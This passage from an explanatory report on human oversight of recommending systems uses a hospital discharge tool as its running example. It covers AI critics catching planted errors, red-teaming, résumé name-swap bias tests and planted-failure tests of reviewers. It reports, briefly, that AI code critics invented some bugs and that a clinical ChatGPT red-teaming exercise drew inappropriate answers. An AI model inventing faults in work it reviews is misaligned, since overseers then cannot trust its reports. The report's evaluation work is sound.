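An AI can also play devil's advocate without an opponent. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model join group discussions of another AI's recommendations. They found some evidence that groups relied on that AI more appropriately when the model argued against the recommendation. The groups did not find the work much more demanding, which is an advantage over the designs people disliked in Buçinca's experiment.

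### Models that find planted errors

AI critics have recently become very good at one kind of checking, finding methodological errors in medical papers. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The team gave 15 language models medical papers with errors planted in them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for human reviewers, according to the Polish technology site GeekWeek. Even the weakest model found more than half.

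The figure for human reviewers comes from a 2008 study, described in *Keep calm and carry on*, in which researchers altered three papers to include nine major and five minor errors and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that attempts to improve peer review have had mixed results in trials, so training reviewers does not seem to be an easy solution.

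The comparison puts the human reviewers at a disadvantage. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and for this reason Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair, GeekWeek reports. A reviewer who found one fatal flaw could reasonably recommend rejection and stop reading, while the models kept going. The reviewers also did not know that the papers contained planted errors, and the models benefited from standards for clinical trials that were less widely used in 2008.

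The old papers might also have been in the models' training data, so Rust's team added 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The best model found 99% of the errors in these. But the newer papers contained the same 14 types of error as the old ones, according to the Russian science journalist Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key. Anthropic makes both of them and the best-performing model. The key leaves less room for favouritism, though human graders would have been a better safeguard against it.

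Economists have found equally fast progress in their own field. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well AI systems detect errors in studies of public policy. In July 2026, one system found 99% of the errors, up from about 30% for the best systems eighteen months earlier. The lowest price of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

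These results are impressive, and a hospital that wants to find score errors should not ignore them. A critic that reads every discharge, with no lapse in attention after the first 20 patients, might catch that the tool had confused two patients' blood results or counted a weekend twice.

### Finding known errors and naming missing considerations

These tests show a hospital how often an AI critic finds faults that somebody has already described, so a high score does not show that the critic can name something the system never measured. Rust's team scored the models on 14 types of error, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott scored theirs on a written classification of research errors. An objection outside the list could not raise a model's detection rate, however good it was.

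Clinical trials are also unusually easy to check in this way, because researchers agree on what a trial report should contain. If a paper does not explain how patients were assigned to treatments, a reader who knows the rules can see the gap. A ward could similarly require every discharge plan to name a carer, and a model would probably enforce that rule very well, but somebody would first have to notice that the metric leaves carers out.

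Errors that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models from 2025 or earlier on 91 real errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than about 21% of them. Today's models are far stronger, so much of the gap between this figure and 96% may reflect their progress. The result is still a reason to test a critic on real failures as well as planted ones.

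Broader tests of AI reviewers have not settled the question either. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 paid human reviews of draft papers with AI reviews of the same drafts. Three former journal editors ranked ten of the pairs and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. If each editor ranked all ten, that is 26 judgements out of 30. Another AI preferred the AI's review every time.

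The editors' preferences are encouraging, but they don't show that the AI found the most important problem with each paper, because people can prefer a critique for being clear and thorough. King and Worthington also mention an earlier comparison of 119 articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

They warn that AI tends towards conventional ideas. That might not be a serious problem for patient A. Discharge planners have worried about carers for decades, so a modern language model asked to criticise the plan would very likely suggest checking on help at home. The suggestion would give the nurse a reason to ask whether A has any help, though it wouldn't establish the answer. This is still an advantage over the students with the shortened fault trees, who had nobody to remind them about the ignition. The tendency towards conventional ideas would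 matter more if A had a carer but the lift in his building had broken down.

Adding more AI critics may not reveal many more problems if they all produce the same objections. A hospital might find more by having one AI and one community nurse question a recommendation than by having five AIs do it.

### The cost of false alarms

Any critic can raise its detection rate by objecting more often. The models in Rust's study reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases without planted errors, according to GeekWeek. Some of those reports may have been right, since the most common one was that a paper's conclusions went further than its results, and well-known medical journals do sometimes publish such papers. A person still has to read each report to find out whether it is right.

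Other evidence suggests that reviewers should check an AI's objections before accepting them. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) found that different AI products gave different verdicts on identical excerpts from research methods. They recommend that a person evaluate the stated concern before accepting that a flaw exists. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also invented some. People who worked with the critic invented fewer problems than the critic did alone.

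Suppose that a critic flags 96% of bad discharges and 20% of sound ones, and that one discharge in 50 is bad. Among 1,000 discharges, it flags about 19 of the 20 bad ones and 196 of the 980 sound ones, so only about 9% of its warnings are right. If the nurse makes an eight-minute call for each warning, she spends almost 29 hours calling, or about 90 minutes for each bad discharge she finds. The critic still saves her a lot of time, because calling every patient would take 400 minutes per bad discharge.

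But the 96% applies to errors of a known type. If the critic has no information about who has a carer, it might flag 20% of discharges whether or not they have this problem. The nurse would then make 200 calls and find four of the 20 patients, spending 400 minutes for each one found. She would do just as well by picking patients at random. After ten calls in a row to families who already have someone at home, she may stop calling.

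Human critics have the same problem. A devil's advocate who must oppose every discharge provides no information by objecting, so the nurse can use only the content of her objection. A ward could use her only when a mistake would do serious harm, or ask her to stop once she has made one specific claim that somebody can check.

### Questions for patient A

The critic's wording often determines whether a question can reveal that the carer is missing. Each question on the left of this table can be answered well even if A would be going home to an empty house, although the questions sound tough.

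| Question that leaves the failure hidden | Likely answer | Question that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Are you sure about this recommendation? | Yes, or an apology | Who will be with A tonight? |
| Is the forecast of three bed-days accurate? | Yes | If we do save three bed-days, how could A still come to harm? |
| Which factors led to this recommendation? | His operation and his blood results | What does the tool know about A's home? |
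| What are the medical risks of discharge? | Low, since he is stable | What would a community nurse want to know before he leaves? |
| Would the recommendation change if he had a fever? | Yes | Would it change if he had no carer? |

"Who will be with A tonight?" is the most direct question, but only a reviewer who has already thought of carers will ask it. A reviewer who doesn't know what the tool leaves out can still put the questions about harm and the community nurse to a colleague, a language model or herself, and the answers may lead her to think of the carer. She then has to ask A or his daughter who will be there.

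## Red-teaming the recommending system

Asking a good question about patient A protects only that patient. If the discharge tool makes the same mistake with other patients, someone has to think of the question again for each of them. Red-teaming means deliberately searching many cases for recommendations that fail. The practice began in military war games and spread to computer security and then to AI, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

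### What a single case cannot show

Some failures are visible only across many recommendations. In the University of Washington experiment where people followed biased hiring advice, a fair system would have recommended the two white men one time in six, so one such shortlist was no reason to object. It would produce ten in a row only about once in 60 million tries, but a manager would notice the streak only if somebody had kept a record of all ten.

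A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the racial bias in the cost-based health algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing thousands of records.

Patient A's discharge is wrong even when considered alone, so a nurse could catch it. But she might treat it as an isolated mistake, and the nurse on the next shift would have to discover the problem again.

### Searching last year's discharges

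In much of the published work on red-teaming, testers write prompts meant to provoke a bad answer from a chatbot. The discharge tool takes no prompts, but the hospital can look for failures among the recommendations the tool has already made.

The hospital first has to decide what to look for. Its managers chose bed-days as the metric, so they may not be the best people to say what it leaves out. Ward staff, community nurses, former patients and their families can describe what went wrong after earlier discharges. The hospital can also start from the assumptions that staff listed when it introduced the tool. Suppose it decides to look at help at home, moving about safely and managing medicines.

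Next, the hospital draws two samples of recommended discharges. The first contains the 150 with the most predicted bed-days saved, because selecting for a high score can also select for problems the score leaves out. The second contains 300 chosen at random, to estimate how common each problem is. The hospital should also review some patients the tool did not recommend for discharge, since a system can do most of its harm to people it doesn't select, as the cost algorithm did.

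A community nurse, a physiotherapist and a social worker then rate each patient on the three dimensions. They see the full record but not the tool's score, because seeing it might pull their ratings towards it, as the suggested mark did with the Greek teachers. If the record has no information about the patient's home, somebody has to phone and ask. Two people should also rate some of the patients independently, because frequent disagreement would mean that a low rating depends heavily on who gave it.

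Finally, the hospital looks for groups with high scores and low ratings. The random sample might produce these made-up results:

| Home situation | Patients | Average bed-days saved | Unsafe to go home, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with someone | 255 | 2.0 | 3 (1%) |
| Lives alone, has help | 30 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Lives alone, has no help | 15 | 3.1 | 6 (40%) |

The last group scores best on the metric, but the raters judge it the worst. It contains 5% of the patients but two-thirds of the unsafe discharges.

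The hospital should check this finding on new patients before acting, because it picked the group after seeing that its results looked bad. If analysts compare 40 groups that do not really differ, about two will still stand out at the usual 5% significance level.

If the pattern holds, the hospital could change the tool to account for help at home, or send these patients for closer review. A nurse with 30 discharges to review would then make one or two eight-minute phone calls instead of 30. For this to work, the ward would have to start recording who has help at home, and the nurse would still need to watch for the unsafe discharges in the first group.

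### Changing one fact at a time

A paired-case test compares two versions of a case that differ in one fact. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes such edits for medical language models, including changes to a patient's demographics, missing context and conflicting details. How to interpret a result depends on whether the fact should affect the recommendation.

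| Fact changed | Recommendation stays the same | Recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a carer is at home (should matter) | The system is blind to carers | It responds to carers, but testers must check the direction and size |
| The patient's name (should not matter) | No sign of bias from this name | The name affects the recommendation, which is a sign of bias |

A tester who tries to add a carer to A's record in the discharge tool will find no field for one, so the tool can't take a carer into account. With a system that reads free text, she could write "daughter staying all week" in one copy of the notes and "nobody at home" in the other, and see whether the recommendation changes. She should run many such pairs, because a system might respond to a carer in one record and ignore the same fact in a longer one.

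Australia offers a rough real-life parallel. Since November 2025, human assessors there have had to enter information about older people's needs into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which classifies them for home-care funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for reassessment after their health got worse received a lower level of support. Worse health should not normally reduce support. It may not be the reason, though, because other answers could have changed between assessments, and some people's earlier level may have come from the previous system. Testers could find out by changing only the health answers and running the tool again.

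A useless system can pass the name test. The discharge tool would pass because it ignores names, and so would a tool that recommended sending everybody home. Testers therefore need both versions. Even then, the name test can miss serious bias. The cost algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's name or race would not have changed the score, even though the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients.

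### Swapping names on résumés

The best-known recent test of the second kind is Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and gave the résumés names associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

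Three language models then ranked the résumés. These embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description and checked whether the groups appeared equally often. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for every combination of model and occupation.

| Comparison | Favoured the first group | Favoured the second group | No significant difference |
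|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White male and Black male names | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White and Black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

In the first three comparisons, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black male names, roughly in line with the US population. But in the last row, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, and the models favoured Black names more often than white ones.

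The original test therefore changed two things at once, the race a name suggests and how common the name is. Black applicants could still lose out if the models prefer common names. But the reversal makes it hard to say that the models simply prefer white applicants. A company trying to fix the problem would need to know which explanation is right.

The percentages also count only tests, so they don't show how large the disadvantage was. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to measure this in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. For one model, they compared how often white men and Black men reached the top 50 by dividing the lower rate by the higher one. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory, and 55% of the screenings fell below it. With a lower threshold of about 0.67, 21% did.

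Both figures include imbalances in either direction, so some of these screenings may have favoured Black men. A fair system would also often fail the 0.8 test. If it chose 50 people at random from 50 white men and 50 Black men, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 32% of the time. If it chose 50 from a very large, evenly split pool, that would happen about 48% of the time. Some of the 55% could therefore be due to chance. Anyone searching for a pattern needs to know how often a fair system would produce it.

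Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 language models decide whether to offer applicants a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points in one small Llama model.

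That Llama model gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving the gap of 3.01 points. A model can therefore look nearly fair on average even when the name changes the outcome for many individual applicants.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a control, a résumé with no name. One model rated both the male and female versions of a well-qualified résumé higher than the nameless version, and another rated both versions of an underqualified résumé lower than its nameless version. Comparing only the male and female versions could have missed both effects. The choice of groups matters too, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026) covers eight combinations of race and gender, with 40 first names for each.

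Removing names from real applications might not solve the problem. Wilson and Caliskan point out that schools, addresses and word choice can also suggest who an applicant is. An employer would still need to compare outcomes for real groups of applicants, and to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the raters check 300 random discharges and find nothing wrong. The hospital cannot conclude that the tool never fails. If p is the true share of bad recommendations, the chance of seeing none in n independent random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

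p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

If no failures appear in n cases, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

A failure rate of 1% may still be too high. In a hospital with 10,000 recommended discharges a year, it would mean 100 bad ones. The bound is also weaker for small groups. If only 40 of the 300 patients live alone, finding no failures does not rule out a failure rate of about 7% among people like patient A.

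The calculation assumes that the raters recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 2%. The hospital could estimate how many they miss by planting known failures among the records.

Above all, the bound covers only the dimensions that the raters considered and the population they sampled. If nobody rated whether patients had help at home, 300 clean cases put no bound on how often recommendations fail because a patient has no carer. Similarly, a clean result from the surgical wards is little evidence of how the tool performs on a ward for people with dementia.

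### Why targeted searches cannot give a failure rate

Searching where failures seem likely helps a red team find them, but it doesn't show how common they are overall. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 recommended discharges, 200 of them for patients over 80 who live alone. A red team checks 100 of those 200, chosen at random, and finds that 30 are unsafe. The hospital should then expect about 60 unsafe discharges among the 200. It can't apply the 30% rate to all 3,000 and expect 900, because the red team checked none of the other 2,800.

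Even that estimate is often impossible, because a red team follows hunches. Someone finds one suspicious discharge, looks for others like it, and stops when she has enough examples. Nobody knows what chance each patient had of getting into such a sample, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

The same problem affects a much-cited medical exercise, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. Eighty clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts to test versions of ChatGPT on realistic cases. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate because of problems with safety, privacy, accuracy or bias. Participants were trying to expose weaknesses, and the models are now old, so this figure doesn't show how often doctors would get a bad answer.

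The exercise was better at showing that an update can break something that used to work. Of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5, 21.5% were inappropriate with later versions. This comparison was possible because every version was given the same prompts, even though the prompts were not a random sample of medical questions.

Complaints are another targeted sample. Aged Care Guide reports the outcomes of reviews that people requested after decisions by Australia's assessment tool. Officials changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%) and upheld the other 92. The remaining requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. The 59% figure is a strong reason to investigate, but it isn't the tool's error rate, since satisfied people had little reason to complain. Others may have received too little support and never asked for a review.

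### Who should take part

People with different backgrounds notice different failures. An engineer might find that the discharge tool uses yesterday's blood results, a physiotherapist might notice that it sends people home before they can climb stairs, and a former patient might point out that the lift in her building is often out of order. A team of only engineers could handle the blood results very well and never hear about the lift.

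*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical faults in models. Some teams in health care are broader. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review that found red-teaming in seven of its studies, describes one approach that brought together clinicians, computer scientists and bioethicists. The review credits this mix with a more complete search. That is plausible, but a fair test would compare a mixed team with an equally large team from one profession.

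A hospital can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure its red teams have missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the kinds that the first team found. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 10 are about half of a total of about 20. The two teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain.

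This estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently and no kind of failure is much harder to find than the others. Two teams of ward nurses would probably both think of medicines and overlook the lift. Their lists would overlap heavily, so the hospital would conclude that it had found nearly every failure.

The people a system affects should therefore help plan the search, not just comment on the results. According to Aged Care Guide, an Australian parliamentary hearing revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction, and that officials had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing assessors' power to override it.

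### Does red-teaming only reassure?

Critics worry that organisations use red-teaming to look responsible. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) accept that it can be valuable but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on practitioners' work at Microsoft, also describes "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work.

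A British case shows how a search can find a pattern of disparities and change little. In February 2024, the Department for Work and Pensions examined a system that selects benefit claims for fraud investigation. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department still saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment, partly because a person always makes the final decision. It gave the same reassurance about race, sex, sexual orientation and religion, which it had not analysed.

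The disparities alone do not prove that the system was unfair, because some groups may have more errors in their claims. But it is a weak defense to say that a human makes the decision, because a caseworker could judge every claim referred to her correctly and never learn that the system had passed over similar claims from another group.

Investigations also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The department is now testing another model to select claims for review, and again stresses that staff make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The article cites Administrative Fairness Lab research that found only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

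The objection is right about this kind of response, but it isn't a good reason to stop searching. The department's analysis found the disparities, and campaigners at the Public Law Project could challenge them after obtaining the document under freedom of information law. The study of the cost algorithm had more effect, because it led the manufacturer to test a less biased prediction target.

An organisation can make bad results harder to ignore by deciding beforehand how it will respond to them. The hospital might agree that if raters judge discharge unsafe for more than 10% of any sizeable group, the tool will stop recommending discharge for that group until somebody fixes the problem. It should name the person responsible, publish the results and test the repaired tool on new cases, because a narrow fix could handle the old ones without helping any other patients.

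Somebody must also have the power to act. In October 2026, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which oversees federal agencies, called for a law change to let assessors override the aged-care algorithm, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The investigation also criticised the health department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, though it did not test whether the algorithm's decisions were clinically sound. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). This route could help people with unusual cases, but not a whole group whose needs the algorithm underestimates, because their cases would not be exceptional.

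## How to measure whether reviewers catch failures

Red-teaming can show that the discharge tool fails patients who live alone without help. The hospital still needs to know how often its nurses stop those discharges, and it can't work that out from its usual records.

A nurse's signature shows that she approved patient A's discharge, but not whether she thought about it for ten minutes or two seconds. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, describe a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and argue that routine approval provides no oversight.

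Agreement rates don't show whether reviewers catch failures. If nurses at a hospital accept 97% of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be excellent, or the nurses may have stopped checking. Looking at what happened to patients afterwards would help only if the hospital recorded the kind of harm that the tool's metric leaves out. The hospital needs cases where it already knows the right answer, which it can get by planting failures among the real recommendations.

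### Three reviewers, 400 cases

Suppose a nurse reviews 400 recommendations, 40 of them planted failures and 360 sound. She flags 24 of the failures and 36 of the sound recommendations. The table compares her with a colleague who approves everything and another who flags 60 recommendations at random.

| | The nurse | Approves everything | Flags 60 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 85% | 100% | 85% |
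| Override rate | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 90% | about 78% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 0% | about 15% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0% | about 15% |

The colleague who approves everything has the highest agreement rate and accuracy but catches no failures. Her accuracy is 90% because 90% of the cases are sound. The colleague who flags at random has the same agreement and override rates as the nurse but catches only a quarter as many failures. Only the detection and false-alarm rates together distinguish the three reviewers. The hospital needs both because a reviewer who flagged all 400 cases would have a perfect detection rate but would also flag every sound case.

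Forty planted failures also give only a rough estimate. If the nurse catches 24 of the 40, the 95% interval is about 45% to 74%, so the nurse might catch fewer than half of such failures or nearly three-quarters.

The test contains far more failures than normal work does. If 1% of recommendations in normal work are bad and the nurse's rates stay the same, then among 1,000 recommendations she will flag six of the ten bad ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so about one flag in 18 will be right. Her detection rate may also be lower in normal work, since people tend to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.

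### Ability and caution

The nurse missed 16 failures. She may not have been able to tell them from sound cases, or she may have had doubts and approved them anyway. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It uses the same model as the earlier calculation about rare failures, in which she flags any case that seems suspicious enough.

Let H be the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. For the nurse,

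d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = −½(0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), is her sensitivity, or how far apart bad and sound recommendations seem to her, in standard deviations. At zero, she would flag both at the same rate. The second, c, is her criterion, or how much suspicion she needs before she flags a case. Zero is neutral, and a positive value like hers means she leans towards approval.

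The difference matters when the hospital wants better results. If managers tell the nurse to be more suspicious, they change c but not d′. With a d′ of 1.53, she could catch 90% of failures only by also flagging 40% of sound cases. In 1,000 live recommendations, she would catch nine of the ten bad ones and raise 396 false alarms. To catch 90% of failures while flagging only the original 10% of sound cases, she would need a d′ of about 2.56.

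Better information might raise the reviewer's d′, which measures how well she can tell failures from sound recommendations. If she has no way to learn who has a carer, her d′ for failures like patient A's is close to zero, however skilled she is.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends testing people both with and without the automated system, so that an organisation can see what the people and the system each contribute. Gan and Gan calculate that testing a reviewer on 100 bad cases and 100 sound ones estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, if the reviewer catches half of the bad cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the sound ones. That is precise enough to tell a weak reviewer from a strong one, but not to detect a small decline from one year to the next.

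### A shift that accuracy can hide

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures to study how recommendations affect people's judgement. The researchers asked 290 people in the UK whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

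Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. Compared with people who had no help, their criterion was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with the explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. It took the longest, at about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation.

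Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. This goes a little too far, because similar overall thresholds don't show that a recommendation moves both groups' thresholds by the same amount. The participants were also members of the public doing word puzzles, so "expert" here does not mean a professional with years of practice.

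A shift in a reviewer's threshold is not always a mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with a useful warning system should use a lower threshold when the system raises an alarm than when it doesn't. The unaided participants were also very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether missing a theme does more harm than reporting one that isn't there.

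On a ward, the same kind of shift could endanger patients while raising the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose that seeing "Discharge today" makes the nurse readier to approve, raising her criterion for flagging by 0.34. Her detection rate falls from 60% to about 47%, and her false-alarm rate from 10% to about 5%. In the 400-case test, her accuracy rises from 87% to 90%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think she had improved, even though she missed five more unsafe discharges.

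### Planting the right kind of failure

Score errors are easy to plant, for example by changing the forecast from 3 bed-days to 30 and recording which reviewers object. Unmeasured failures are harder to plant because the tool's forecast has to stay correct. The decisive fact must be missing from the tool's inputs but available to the reviewer. A planted case might have steady blood results, an accurate forecast of three bed-days, and a line in the nursing notes saying that the patient's daughter has moved abroad. Failures that a red team has already found are a good source of such cases.

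People who build tests for AI reviewers have had the same problem. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to insert 100 errors into research papers, ten in each. The first errors were so obvious that AI models found nearly all of them. To make the errors harder to find, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. For example, they removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure, so a reviewer had to notice that it was missing. A hospital could likewise leave the "carer" line out of some records and see whether anyone asks about it.

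Next, the hospital has to confirm that each planted recommendation is wrong. A community nurse, a physiotherapist and a doctor could each read the full facts and decide separately whether the patient should go home. If they disagree, the hospital should drop the case, because a reviewing nurse who approves the recommendation may have a reasonable opinion. Even experts' verdicts need checking, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected some changes that their own projects had already accepted.

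The hospital can learn more by varying where it puts the decisive fact. It could put "lives alone" on the discharge screen in some cases, put it deep in the notes in others, and leave it out of the rest, so that the nurse could find out only by phoning a relative. If she catches most of the first group and few of the second, she isn't finding the fact in the notes. If she misses even the cases where it's on the screen, she is either not noticing it or not acting on it.

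The test should therefore record what reviewers notice as well as what they decide. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with the help of an AI whose ratings included planted errors. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 17% of the others. Many seem to have recognised a bad rating without changing their own. That may be harmless if their own rating was already right, but a nurse's doubts about a discharge don't help the patient if the nurse approves it anyway.

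Planted cases should also be sparse and varied. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI systems, spreads 12 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, across three copies of each paper and adds a clean copy to measure false alarms. The same precautions make sense with people, who might start looking for planted failures if every third case were bad.

Above all, the hospital should report the two kinds of error separately. Suppose the nurse caught 24 of the 40 planted failures, or 60%. If 20 of the 40 were score errors and she caught 18 of them, she caught only six of the 20 unmeasured failures. The overall rate would conceal that she caught 90% of the score errors but only 30% of the unmeasured failures.

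Planted test cases are harder to withdraw safely on a ward than at a desk. If a discharge team works from files, the hospital could add invented records to its queue without any risk of sending a real patient home. Ward nurses know their patients, so the hospital would have to attach a false recommendation to a real one and have somebody ready to cancel the discharge as soon as the nurse approved it. If that person were on a break, the patient could be sent home by mistake. A simulated ward with actors would be safer, but nurses would know they were being tested.

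### What airports have learned

Airport security has the best-known programme of planted failures. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener straight away if she has caught a fictional threat. Many countries require it. At many European airports, EU rules mean that screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

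*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which screeners' detection of threats rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may differ from the others in other ways, and performance data are often secret, so outsiders can check very little.

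Becker and colleagues' own experiments are easier to interpret. Students searched for a letter T among L shapes, and only one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays with planted targets, with feedback after each, raised the share of real targets that students found, while false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection of the letter planted more often rose from about 71% to 79%.

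The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In one version, students looked for both T and O, but every planted target was the same letter, and students got no better at finding the other one. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that students tended to look first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the result.

So if the hospital plants only absurd forecasts, nurses may get better at spotting those and no better at noticing a missing carer. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples might help people find a whole category, such as weapons, but they have not tested this. Perhaps a mixture of missing carers, broken lifts and unheated flats would prompt nurses to think about the home in general, though the experiments used letters on a screen, which is a very different task.

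### Recognising the test

Reviewers may learn to spot planted cases by their style. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images with inserted threats. About a third of the images looked unrealistic, for instance because a weapon lay somewhere no terrorist would hide it. Of the threats placed among loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those in bags.

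Screeners at this airport caught 88% of inserted threat images on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to detect. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on inserted images also do well on a separate certification test.

On the ward, a patient number in the wrong format or suspiciously well-written notes might give away a planted failure. Suppose ten of the 40 planted failures have such a flaw and the nurse catches all ten because of it. Her total of 24 catches then includes only 14 of the other 30 failures, so her real detection rate is nearer 47% than 60%.

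To check whether nurses flag cases because they seem invented, the hospital can have the people who wrote the failing cases write some sound ones too. If nurses flag 25% of the invented sound cases and 10% of the ordinary ones, they are probably reacting to signs that the cases were invented. The hospital should also retire cases after use, because nurses may tell each other about them.

The hospital should tell nurses that planted cases will appear, but not when. Secret testing might show more accurately how nurses work on an ordinary day, but a nurse who finds out may stop trusting her managers, and may dismiss a real failure as another test. Airports largely avoid this confusion by revealing each planted threat as soon as the screener catches it. A ward could do the same, and require nurses to treat every recommendation as real until told otherwise. It should also tell patients how it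 uses their records, and never delay a real patient's care for a test.

Reviewers may welcome feedback from planted cases, because it at least lets them know when they have caught a failure. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference.

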